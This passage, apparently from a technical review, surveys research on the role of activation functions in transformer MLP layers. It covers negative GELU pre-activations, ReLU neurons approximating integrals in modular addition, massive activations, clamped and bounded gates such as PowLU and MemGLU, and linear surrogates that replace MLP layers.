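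Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network to answer "true" if a picture resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The network relied almost entirely on a single eigenvector, because squaring the picture's match with that eigenvector gives a large value whether the match is positive or negative. A ReLU neuron would have needed a second neuron with the opposite weights to cover both cases.

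This network also benefited greatly from a bias, unlike the others they trained. Its task requires a threshold for how strong the resemblance must be, and a product of two weighted sums has no threshold of its own. Biases make bilinear neurons more flexible in general by adding linear terms and a constant. For instance, ½ − ½ · (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y) equals XOR, so one bilinear neuron can compute XOR, which takes two ReLU neurons.

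### Information in negative pre-activations

A ReLU neuron outputs 0 for pre-activations of both −0.75 and −3, but GELU turns the first into −0.17 and the second into −0.004. Interpretability researchers usually ignore this difference. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use it.

One group of researchers studied neurons whose pre-activations have an unusual distribution. For each neuron, they rescaled the pre-activations on Wikipedia text to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance to a bell curve. This distance is how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a large distance, which they call Wasserstein neurons, tend to give very different responses to very similar inputs.

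They replaced the pre-activation a of this small set of neurons with max(a, 0), which sets negative values to zero as a ReLU does, and changed nothing else. They compared this with two controls. One applied the same change to an equal number of random neurons in each layer. The other applied it to the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, choosing enough of them to raise the model's perplexity as much as the original intervention did.

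| Model | Wasserstein neurons changed per layer | Other neurons needed for the same rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 35–40% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | about 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% | about 20% |

Changing 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and changing 5% doubled that of Qwen. Random neurons had far less effect.

Kong and colleagues also tested grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, each pairing a grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Changing 1% of Wasserstein neurons greatly reduced accuracy, especially in Llama and Mistral, while neither control did. In Llama, the extra errors relative to the matched control were on determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, not on nouns, main verbs or adjectives. The 2026 conference version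 of *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* also reports that the matched control did more harm than the Wasserstein intervention on tests unrelated to grammar. So the grammatical errors are not just a sign of a generally weaker model.

One neuron in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B shows what the negative values might encode. Kong and colleagues formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten that the neuron separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. Most of the ten pairs involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of them, both pre-activations were negative but by very different amounts, so a ReLU would have output zero for both tokens.

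Such pairs made up at least 30% of the most separated pairs in every layer of this model except layer 1. They were less common in Llama, where the two pre-activations usually had opposite signs. When Kong and colleagues removed the negative values in Llama, the damage was still greater in layers with more of these pairs, and it was greatest in the early layers. In OPT, which uses ReLU, the unusual part of the distribution is on the positive side instead.

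If a neuron outputs about −0.15 on most tokens, replacing these values with zero removes a constant that later layers may rely on, so the intervention could hurt performance even if the variation around that constant carries no information. Replacing the negative activations with their average instead would separate the two effects. The pattern across Llama's layers makes it less likely that the constant is all that matters, but this is only a correlation.

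Even so, the results are evidence against treating GELU and SiLU as ReLU. Removing the negative side of the curve from 1% of neurons does too much damage for that side to be just a harmless by-product of smoothness.

### ReLU neurons that add up to an integral

A group of ReLU neurons can approximate a curve, even though each ReLU is made of two straight pieces. The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers with 512 ReLU neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. They fixed the attention so that it only averages the two numbers' representations, so the MLP does all the non-linear computation.

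The network represents each number as a point on a circle. On the ten-hour clock from the earlier example, averaging the points for 6 and 9 gives a point at an angle of 270 degrees, halfway between their angles. The MLP then has to double that angle to reach the position of 5, the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15.

A neuron that squared its input could do this directly, because cos²θ = ½ + ½ · cos 2θ. ReLU neurons have to share the work. Each has a preferred angle φ. If the averaged point lies at angle s, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s − φ)), and it writes a vector that points in the direction 2φ. Five neurons are enough to see how this works. Suppose s is 40 degrees:

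| Preferred angle φ | Activation | Direction written (2φ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.77 | 0° |
| 72° | 0.85 | 144° |
| 144° | 0 | 288° |
| 216° | 0 | 72° |
| 288° | 0 | 216° |

The two active neurons write vectors at 0 and 144 degrees, and their sum points to 81 degrees, very close to the correct 80. For any other s, these five neurons also come within two degrees of the right answer. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over the whole circle:

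∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) · cos(2φ − t) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2s − t)

Here t is the angle of a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when t = 2s, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

A finite network approximates this integral by summing the areas of rectangles. Yip and colleagues sorted the neurons by preferred angle and treated each one as a rectangle. The neuron's weights set the width, and its activation times its effect on the answer sets the height.

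The trained weights fit this account closely. The network uses four circles at once, and a step of 1 turns the point by a different angle on each. Almost every neuron contributes to only one circle. On the circle examined most closely, the output angle is twice the input angle (R² above 0.99), and the preferred angles are spread roughly evenly, about three degrees apart on average.

When Yip and colleagues ran every possible input, the rectangles missed the true integral by only 3–5% of its average size. Checking every input tells us little about why the network works, so they also derived a limit on the error from the weights alone. The slope of the curve that the rectangles approximate is never steeper than 2, so the curve's height at a distance d from a neuron's angle differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. The limit is the sum of these worst cases, plus a small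 allowance for output angles that are not exactly double the input angles, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of weights.

| Circle (frequency) | Actual error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

An error limit of 1 would be useless because a layer that output nothing would meet it. The limits are below 1 but at least ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling, which they couldn't account for efficiently. The limits don't prove that the network always gives the right answer. They also apply to the part of the ReLU that does the doubling. A ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2. The linear term, z/2, contributes nothing to the integral, and |z| plays the role that z² plays in GELU.

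The formula also predicts too low a score for the correct answer when two numbers are almost opposite each other on a circle. Their average is then close to the centre, so the signal nearly vanishes. The real scores are higher because most neurons carry a second, weaker signal at twice their main frequency.

Other training runs gave similar but less tidy results. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron read from and wrote to the same circle. In 78 of those 100, the doubling held with an R² above 0.9 on all circles. Yip and colleagues call the analysis highly labour-intensive, and these networks have only 3,481 possible inputs, so extending it to a language model would need automated tools.

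*ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a related workshop paper by Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024), concludes that the result overturns the idea of neurons as on-off switches that test for features. That seems right, at least for this network. A neuron on the ten-hour clock with a preferred angle of 270 degrees responds most strongly, and equally, to 7 + 7, 7 + 8 and 8 + 8, and it is active on 40 of the 100 possible pairs. Whenever it is active, it pushes the output towards 5. That is correct for 7 + 8 but wrong for the other two, which end in 4 and 6, and the network gets those right only because other neurons shift the total towards the correct answer.

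## Does the non-linearity keep activations within a usable range?

Gurnee and colleagues list activation range management as a possible role for the non-linearity, but they don't define it. It could mean at least three things:

- cutting off negative values
- capping positive values
- controlling the size of the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream

The outputs of ReLU, GELU and SiLU have a lower limit but no upper one. Capping the combined output takes a second neuron, as in the two-neuron step. The lower limit doesn't stop the layer from writing large negative values to the residual stream, because an activation of 500 with an output weight of −1 adds −500. In a SwiGLU neuron, the lower limit applies to the gate but not to the activation.

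ReLU reduces the overall size of activations. If pre-activations follow a bell curve around zero with a root mean square of 1, the outputs have a root mean square of 0.71. But the factor is the same at every scale, so a root mean square of 100 becomes 71, and ReLU can't bring a signal that has grown too large back to its normal size.

### What normalisation does

Normalisation layers can keep activations within a usable range. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The vector (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13), and so does (300, 400). With d entries, the result always has length √d, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a learned scale, but we can count these scales as part of the next weight matrix. In a layer without biases, a neuron's pre-activation therefore can't exceed 64 times the length of its input weight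 vector, however large the residual stream is. For fixed weights, this also limits how much the MLP layer can add to the residual stream.

Pre-norm, the usual arrangement, normalises only the copy of the residual stream that each layer reads. The stream itself keeps everything that earlier layers have added, and a layer with large enough weights can still add a very large vector.

### Why a gated neuron can square its input

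A SwiGLU neuron outputs SiLU(g) · u. If its gate weights and value weights are identical, g and u both equal some number z, and for large positive z the activation is close to z². It is 15.7 at z = 4, 64 at z = 8 and 256 at z = 16, where a SiLU neuron without a gate would output 3.9, 8 and 16. Normalisation fixes the length of the input x, so z can grow only if x points more directly along the weights or the weights grow. Doubling both sets of weights quadruples the activation.

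Squared ReLU, which Nvidia's Nemotron models use, has no gate but grows quadratically, as SwiGLU does. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares the two functions in a transformer design that keeps its weight and hidden vectors at length 1. With the same number of parameters, SwiGLU reached a training loss up to 1% lower, and the gap grew with the amount of computation. Since both functions grow quadratically, that growth alone can't explain SwiGLU's advantage here.

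### Massive activations in Llama 2 7B

Many trained models have a few values in the residual stream, called massive activations, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through Llama 2 7B, which has 32 MLP layers. The second MLP layer writes them into a few coordinates of a few tokens. They persist through most of the model because the layers in between add values to those coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The 31st MLP layer cancels them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

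The second MLP layer produces these values by squaring. On the affected tokens, SiLU passes the gates' inputs on almost unchanged, as it does for large positive numbers, so each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. The layer's output in an affected coordinate is then approximately

λ · (s · x)²

where s is a direction of length 1 and λ is an unusually large number. This is the sum of squares that describes a bilinear layer, with one term dominating. Since x has length 64, (s · x)² is 4,096 times the squared cosine of the angle between x and s. For a random x it is about 1, and for an x that points exactly along s it is 4,096. The affected coordinates all share nearly the same s, which explains why they grow together and in fixed proportions.

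Whether a token triggers massive activations depends more on its position in the text than on its meaning. Of the model's 32,000 vocabulary items, 31,887 trigger them when they come first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards s. Full stops and line breaks can also trigger massive activations.

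Normalisation then makes these tokens look nearly identical to later layers. Suppose one of 4,096 entries is 2,000 and the others are all 1. After RMSNorm, the large entry is 64 and the others are about 0.03, so little remains of what distinguished this token from others. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations serve as "implicit parameters", a constant stored in the model's activations instead of its weights. Attention heads use this constant as a default target. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token has useful information for it, the head can put most of its attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

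Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each, to see which parts of the design produce the large values.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU with pre-norm) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| GELU MLP instead of SwiGLU | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 520 | 9.8 |
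| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 153 | 10.0 |

The GELU model's values are almost as large, so gates aren't necessary for massive activations. Even with a single linear map in place of each MLP, activations reached 688, although they grew over several layers instead of one. The non-linearity therefore makes the growth more abrupt instead of keeping activations in range. Normalising each layer's output, which directly controls what the layer adds to the stream, removed most of the growth and slightly improved perplexity. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as a by-product of pre-norm that is useful to models but not strictly necessary.

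### Outliers that rescale the rest of the vector

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that a model uses outliers to control the size of the other values. If the ordinary part of a residual vector has length 64 and one outlier coordinate is also 64, normalisation shrinks the ordinary part to 71% of the length it would have without the outlier. An outlier of 640 shrinks it to 10%. The learned scale that follows can then almost erase the outlier. In models that rely on this mechanism, the scale for outlier coordinates can be as low as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1.

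On this account, large values help keep activations in range because they let a model reduce the signal that a layer receives. Some of these outliers appear in the same coordinates on nearly every token, like the constant component that Tuomi found setting neurons' thresholds in Phi-2, although Qiu and colleagues attribute a different function to the outliers.

They tested the idea by capping the residual stream while training 2-billion-parameter models. With a cap of 100 or lower, training diverged. With a cap of 1,000, the loss was 0.006 higher than without one, and the loss curve spiked often. When they instead added explicit gates after the attention and normalisation layers, the largest value fell from about 6,000 to 430 and the loss improved from 1.964 to 1.951. So the model seems to need some way to rescale its activations, but outliers are only one option.

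DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a tanh applied to each entry separately. Unlike ReLU or GELU, tanh caps positive values. Sun and colleagues found that DynamicTanh didn't hurt performance, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' experiments it raised the loss by 0.259. The learning rate may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at about 14 times the learning rate Sun and colleagues used, and their plain DynamicTanh version diverged until they lowered the rate to roughly an eighth of its usual value. Rescaling by outliers may matter mainly because it allows faster training.

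### What low-precision arithmetic changes

A computer's number format limits how large or small activations can be. The 16-bit format BF16, which is common in training, can hold values up to about 10³⁸. Eight-bit formats, known as FP8, are faster but cover a much smaller range. The more precise of the two common FP8 formats holds positive values from about 0.002 to 448.

To fit activations into this range, training software divides a whole array by a scaling factor. If the largest value is 100, values below about 0.0002 round to zero. If a single SwiGLU neuron with g = u = 100 outputs 10,000, the factor must be 100 times as large, and the cutoff rises to about 0.02. One outlier can therefore erase information from neurons that are working normally. Newer methods limit this loss to the outlier's own block by using a separate factor for each block of the array.

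*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) identifies SwiGLU as a notable amplifier of outliers. It cites earlier work in which a rescaled version, Smooth-SwiGLU, stabilised FP8 training runs that had diverged. It also cites evidence that gated units in general and pre-norm layers amplify outliers, so the gate's activation function is only part of the problem.

The speed of FP8 is a strong reason to keep trying to train with it. The *Apertus* (2025) team switched the 8-billion-parameter version of its open model to FP8 late in training, which let it process 26% more tokens per second. The loss rose by only about 0.01 at first, but after 300 billion tokens it rose much further, and the team went back to the higher precision. They don't trace this failure to the MLPs. In separate work, they reordered the normalisation layers, which made FP8 training more stable and greatly reduced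 outliers.

### An activation blow-up in Step 3.5 Flash

Activations can also grow out of control without any sign in the loss. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun's technical report on a 196-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, describes such a case. Most of the model's layers contain 288 small MLPs, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. During training, the outputs of one or two experts in some of the deepest layers grew rapidly, while those of the median expert stayed stable.

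StepFun's researchers found that frequent two-token sequences triggered the extreme values. An expert could specialise in the first token of such a pair and predict the second. If its output were large enough, no other layer could change the prediction, because the final normalisation would shrink everything else. For example, if the expert's output is ten times as long as the rest of the final vector and at right angles to it, the rest is only about 10% as long as the whole vector after normalisation.

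SwiGLU made these outputs possible even though the runaway experts' gate and value vectors had ordinary norms. Suppose an expert has 100 neurons, and its gate and value vectors each have norm 10. If both vectors are spread evenly, every entry is 1, every product is 1 and the activation vector also has norm 10. If both are concentrated on the same neuron, that neuron's activation is 10 · 10 = 100. The researchers found this concentration in the runaway experts. They also blame the optimiser, Muon, which keeps making large updates in the same direction even when the gradients are small.

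The researchers tried two remedies. Rescaling the expert's weight matrices whenever their outputs passed a limit only delayed the growth. Clipping each neuron's activation before it reached the output weights kept the experts stable, and the researchers report negligible side effects because normal activations rarely reach the limit. The training loss looked the same with either remedy or with none, so they recommend monitoring the ratio between the largest and the median expert instead.

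### Clamps and slower-growing gates

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a similar reason for its clamp, which limits the gate and the linear value to 10. Sudden rises in the model's training loss consistently coincided with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers. The developers report that clamping eliminated the outliers without harming performance. They also changed how the model assigns tokens to experts, and say they don't fully understand why either measure works.

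OpenAI's two open-weight models have a lower limit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their SwiGLU as "unconventional, including clamping and a residual connection". The documentation of a model-compression library, LLM Compressor's *gpt oss*, gives the formula:

activation = (u + 1) · g · sigmoid(1.702g), with g and u clamped at 7

The constant 1.702 comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's approximation to GELU, so the gate is closer to GELU than to SiLU. The added 1, presumably the "residual connection", lets a neuron with u = 0 pass on its gate's output. The largest possible activation is 8 · 7 = 56. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS* developer documentation gives numerical stability as the reason for the clamp.

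A clamp discards information, because every input above the limit produces the same output. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, propose a gate that slows down gradually instead. For negative g it is the same as SwiGLU. For positive g, with the setting they chose, the activation is

u · g^(3/(√g + 1)) · sigmoid(g)

The exponent is 1 at g = 4, where PowLU equals SwiGLU, and falls towards 0 as g grows.

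| g and u | SwiGLU | DeepSeek-V4 clamp | gpt-oss | PowLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.7 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 20 | 15.7 |
| 16 | 256 | 100 | 56 | 84 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 56 | 351 |

The PowLU gate alone peaks at about 5.3 near g = 13 and then declines slowly towards 1. The linear value u has no limit, so very large activations are still possible.

Jiang and colleagues at Ant Group compared PowLU with SwiGLU in mixture-of-experts models. In small models, the two gave almost the same loss. In a model with 7.9 billion parameters, PowLU scored higher than both plain and clamped SwiGLU on 13 of 17 benchmarks. In a model with 124 billion parameters, it beat plain SwiGLU on 12 of 17. Many of the margins are small, so the safest reading is that PowLU's slower growth did no harm.

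The evidence that PowLU makes training more stable is weaker. In one large FP8 run with SwiGLU, the loss began to spike after about 76,200 steps. A clamped version delayed the spikes until about step 77,000, and a PowLU version had none in the period shown. Jiang and colleagues switched to these two versions from SwiGLU partway through training, and they show one run of each. SwiGLU in BF16 was also stable, so in this comparison quadratic growth caused loss spikes only when combined with the narrower FP8 format.

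### A gate that falls back to zero

These designs all leave the gate open, or nearly so, for moderately large inputs. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie tested a much stricter limit. Their MemGLU replaces SiLU(g) with

c · tanh(g) / cosh(g)

which peaks at c/2 when g is 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. They set c to about 0.6 in a model with 9 million parameters and 0.7 in one with 30 million, so that the gates' outputs had the same root mean square as SwiGLU's at the start of training. At g = 5, SiLU outputs 4.97 and the larger model's MemGLU gate outputs 0.009.

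They trained three pairs of models at each size, giving both models in a pair the same initial weights and data order. They then altered the gates of the trained SwiGLU models wherever g was above 0.88, without further training.

| | 9M parameters | 30M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 50 million | 500 million |
| Loss with SwiGLU | 5.727 | 3.554 |
| Loss with MemGLU | 5.720 | 3.558 |
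| Added loss in trained SwiGLU model: gate held at its value for g = 0.88 | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Added loss: gate faded out | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Added loss: gate set to zero | 0.403 | 0.960 |

MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's in the smaller model and 0.12% higher in the larger one. Capping the larger SwiGLU model's gate after training increased loss about 28 times as much as training with MemGLU from the start.

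The trained SwiGLU models depend heavily on a small number of large gate values. In the larger model, only 5% of gate inputs were above 0.88, but the corresponding neurons accounted for 55% of the total squared activation. With MemGLU, 4% of gate inputs were still beyond the peak, and they contributed about 9% of the total. The MemGLU models still used the falling part of the curve, but they relied more on moderate gate values.

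This dependence seems to come from how the model was trained rather than from a need for large activations. A model trained with an open gate stores information in large activations, so removing them does damage, but a model trained without one finds another arrangement that works about as well. Ablations in general have the same limit. If a trained model gets worse when we remove part of a curve, its weights rely on that part, but another model could learn the task without it.

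The experiment is too small to answer the question for large models. A loss of 5.73 corresponds to a perplexity of about 300, which means the smaller model had learned little. MemGLU did better in all three comparisons at one size and worse in all three at the other, and two sizes aren't enough to show whether the gap would keep growing. Setting c to 1 in the smaller model lowered MemGLU's loss to 5.697, so the gate's overall scale mattered more than the choice between the two gates.

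MemGLU also changes the negative side of the curve slightly. At g = −0.88, the larger model's gate outputs −0.35, compared with −0.26 for SiLU. At g = −1.5, both output about −0.27, and both return towards zero as g becomes more negative. The difference is small, but any benefit from it could hide harm from closing the positive side.

The cut-off at 0.88 is also far stricter than the limits of 7 or 10 in released models, so the damage from capping activations in trained models is weak evidence about the effect of those limits.

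Qiu and colleagues checked this at a larger scale. In models with 2 billion parameters, they compared SwiGLU with an older gated MLP whose gate is a plain sigmoid and so never exceeds 1.

| Model | Loss with SwiGLU | Loss with sigmoid gate | Largest activation with SwiGLU | Largest with sigmoid gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.964 | 1.975 | 6,000 | 1,300 |
| With gated attention | 1.957 | 1.955 | 2,800 | 800 |
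| With gated attention and gated normalisation | 1.951 | 1.948 | 430 | 280 |

SwiGLU does better than the sigmoid gate only in the standard model. When the model has explicit gates for rescaling, the sigmoid gate does at least as well, although differences of 0.002 or 0.003 are too small to rank the two. Qiu and colleagues infer that SwiGLU's usual advantage comes partly from producing the outliers that a standard model uses for rescaling. The benefit of an unbounded gate therefore seems to depend on the rest of the architecture.

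Capping the gates of a trained SwiGLU model and then continuing to train it would directly test whether its weights have adapted to SwiGLU. Jiang and colleagues did something close to this when they switched a large model from SwiGLU to PowLU partway through training. After a recovery period, the loss followed a smooth course, as we would expect if the weights had adapted to SwiGLU but could adapt again.

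## How much of an MLP's work needs the non-linearity?

If a linear map can replace an MLP layer without making the model's predictions much worse, then ANDs, thresholds and products can't account for much of what that layer adds to the average prediction. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tried this replacement in six models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

### Swapping a layer for a linear map

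Balogh recorded a layer's inputs x and its outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then solved for the matrix W and vector b that make Wx + b closest to the outputs. This linear surrogate approximates the layer with the non-linearity σ in place, so it differs from W_out · W_in, the map that remains when σ is deleted. For example, if a ReLU neuron's pre-activation z has a standard normal distribution, deleting the ReLU leaves z, while the surrogate is 0.5z + 0.40.

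The model then runs with the surrogate in place of that one MLP, and the rise in perplexity on other text measures how much worse its predictions get. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rises by 1.6% when the loss goes up by 0.016, and by 513% when the loss goes up by 1.81.

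| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Cost | Most expensive layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 8 | 1.6% | 23 (last) | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 5 | 0.4% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 29% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 10 | 1.9% | 0 (first) | 513% |

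The GPT-2 Medium results leave out layer 0, so we don't know whether its first layer is as sensitive as Pythia-2.8B's. In GPT-2 Large, replacing layer 0 degraded performance by only 1.8%.

Balogh suspects that the difference between the families arises because GPT-2 runs attention and the MLP in sequence, while Pythia runs them in parallel. GPT-2's MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. Pythia's MLP reads the same input as attention, so it may have to do more of the computation. But the families also differ in how they encode position and in their training data, and two families aren't enough to separate these causes. The models are also small and old by current standards, and none of the six has gated MLPs.

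Replacing several MLPs together raises perplexity far more than the single-layer results suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%. If these increases simply compounded, replacing layers 10 to 13 together would raise it by at most 10%, and replacing layers 4 to 15 by at most 35%. The measured rises were 18% and 246%, though on different stretches of text. One likely reason is that when only one MLP is replaced, the other 23 can compensate. Each later surrogate also receives inputs that the earlier ones have distorted, unlike the inputs Balogh fitted it to.

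Further training repairs much of this damage. With layers 10 to 13 replaced by fixed linear maps and the rest of the model trained further on Wikipedia text, perplexity fell 13.5% below the original model's. A control model that kept all its MLPs and received the same amount of training improved by 14.8%. Only a version that kept both the MLPs and the linear maps, and learned how to mix them, did better than the control, at 17.3%. These figures suggest that a linear path is a useful addition, but they don't show that the MLPs in these layers did any harm, although Balogh concludes that they were "actively harmful".

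### Which tokens need the non-linearity?

Balogh also trained a gate that chooses between the MLP and its surrogate for each token. The simplest version compares a weighted sum of the layer's input with a threshold and has d + 1 parameters, or 1,025 in GPT-2 Medium. In the GPT-2 models, such gates sent 25–56% of tokens to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

The gates are poor at identifying which tokens need the MLP. Given one token that needs it more than the median and one that needs it less, they rank the two correctly only 54–61% of the time. They still perform well because most tokens hardly need it. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the surrogate raises the loss by 0.003 or less on half of all tokens, but by more than 0.45 on the worst 5%. Those 5% add at least 0.022 to the average loss, which is about the surrogate's total effect on that average, so the increases and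 decreases on the other 95% roughly cancel.

With degradation this uneven, even a random choice of tokens would look good. If using the surrogate for every token makes the model 1.6–2.5% worse, using it for a random 40% should make the model about 0.6–1% worse. The trained gates do better than that, and at four of the 23 layers the gated model was slightly better than the original. The largest improvement was 0.1%, which is small enough to come from choosing the best of four gate designs for each layer.

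A token's identity does not predict where the non-linearity matters. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the layer 12 surrogate raised the loss by more than 0.05 on average, over at least ten occurrences. Of the 149 that appeared in a second set of Wikipedia articles, only 47 still passed the cut-off, and for 40 the surrogate did better than the MLP. The correlation between a token's average loss increase in the two sets was 0.04, and on fiction it was −0.06.

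Part of this failure comes from the way the list was made. A token that occurs ten times gets on the list if just one occurrence has a cost of 0.6, and about one occurrence in 20 has a cost above 0.45. Even so, if the token itself had a strong effect, there should have been some correlation. We would expect none if the non-linearity computes conjunctions. The token " security" needs an AND gate after "social" but not after "airport", so its average cost would depend on which phrases a text contains.

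Balogh goes further and calls the need for non-linearity "fully contextual", but the evidence for that is thin. Neither a token's embedding nor what earlier layers add to it predicts the need well. At layer 23, a gate given only what earlier layers had added ranked pairs correctly 60.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for one given only the embedding. At layers 1 and 12, the two gates were within one percentage point.

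### A close fit can still be a costly swap

Another way to score a surrogate is by R², the share of the variance in the layer's output that it explains. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) measured both R² and the rise in perplexity for every layer of three small models and for two layers of the larger TinyLlama. The rises below are in points of perplexity, from starting values of about 64 for GPT-2 Small, 41 for Llama-160M and 20 for TinyLlama.

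| Model | Layer | R² | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Llama-160M | 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| Llama-160M | 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| Llama-160M | 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | one early, one late | 0.04–0.07 | 2.9–5.1 |

In Llama-160M, a surrogate that explains 96% of the variance nearly triples perplexity, while in TinyLlama, a surrogate that explains almost none of the variance raises perplexity by 15–26%.

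R² can mislead because a few outlier coordinates can make up most of the variance. If one of 768 output coordinates has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1, a surrogate that predicts only the outlier has an R² of 0.93. Layer 2 of GPT-2 Small is similar, with an R² of 0.996 overall but only 0.16 for the median coordinate, and a map with a single output direction does nearly as well as the full surrogate. Layer 0 of Pythia-160M has an R² of 0.92 overall and 0.89 for the median coordinate, so it is close to linear.

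The same outliers can make a layer look less linear than it is. When Whipp trained a linear map for layer 1 of GPT-2 Small by gradient descent, the map had an R² of 0.25 after 3,000 steps, whereas the exact solution has 0.95.

The rise in perplexity also depends on the set-up. In layer 2 of Pythia-160M, Balogh and Whipp found similar rises in two set-ups, about 53 and 56 points, but in layer 0 the rises were about 8 and 52.

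GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, but their most linear layers are in different places. Whipp concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural". The comparison rules out GELU as the explanation, but the two models also arrange attention and MLPs differently, and Balogh suspects that this architectural difference is the cause. Within one model, the pattern across layers was nearly the same on Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles.

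### Switching neurons in GPT-2 Small

In a second paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh looked at the part of the output that the surrogate misses. The clearest results come from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 MLP neurons. Balogh fitted a surrogate, measured its error on each of 500,000 tokens, and counted a neuron as "on" when its activation was above 0.1.

Seven neurons were on for 75–99% of the tokens that the surrogate handled best, but for only 16–26% of those it handled worst. Neuron 2123 showed the opposite pattern, being on for 0.4% of the best-handled tokens and 81% of the worst-handled. Balogh describes the seven as a quorum and neuron 2123 as an "exception handler" that fires when they do not agree.

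| How many of the seven are on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Length of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The last column shows the effect of removing the whole MLP from the tokens in each row, so it measures the importance of the whole layer, not of its non-linearity alone. Removing a purely linear layer would also tend to hurt more where its output vector is longer, and here that vector is 2.8 times as long in the top row as in the bottom one. Replacing the MLP with its surrogate separately for each row would isolate the effect of the non-linearity.

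Neuron 2123 indicates the state of the layer but doesn't control it. Zeroing it changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. In a follow-up, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) zeroed 20 neurons linked to the exceptions, including neuron 2123, and perplexity rose by 2.1%.

Balogh's controls support some parts of this account better than others. Neuron 2123 and each of the seven are 93–98% mutually exclusive, meaning that both are on for only 2–7% of the tokens where at least one is on. This is weak evidence of a switch, because two independent neurons that are on for 11.3% and 78.3% of tokens would already be 89% exclusive. Balogh also drew 1,000 random groups, each with seven neurons that are usually on and one that is rarely on, and 220 of them were more exclusive than the real group.

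None of the random groups matched the gradient in the third column of the table, where neuron 2123's rate falls by 94 percentage points from the top row to the bottom. The largest fall for a random group was 54 points. But Balogh had picked the real eight from 3,072 neurons because they differed most between well-fitted and badly fitted tokens, which gave them an advantage over the random groups. A fairer control would run the same search on an untrained model. Balogh did test an untrained GPT-2 and found no gradient, but checked only the neurons with the same numbers, and neuron numbers don't correspond between networks with different weights. The same problem affects the checks on GPT-2 Medium and Large.

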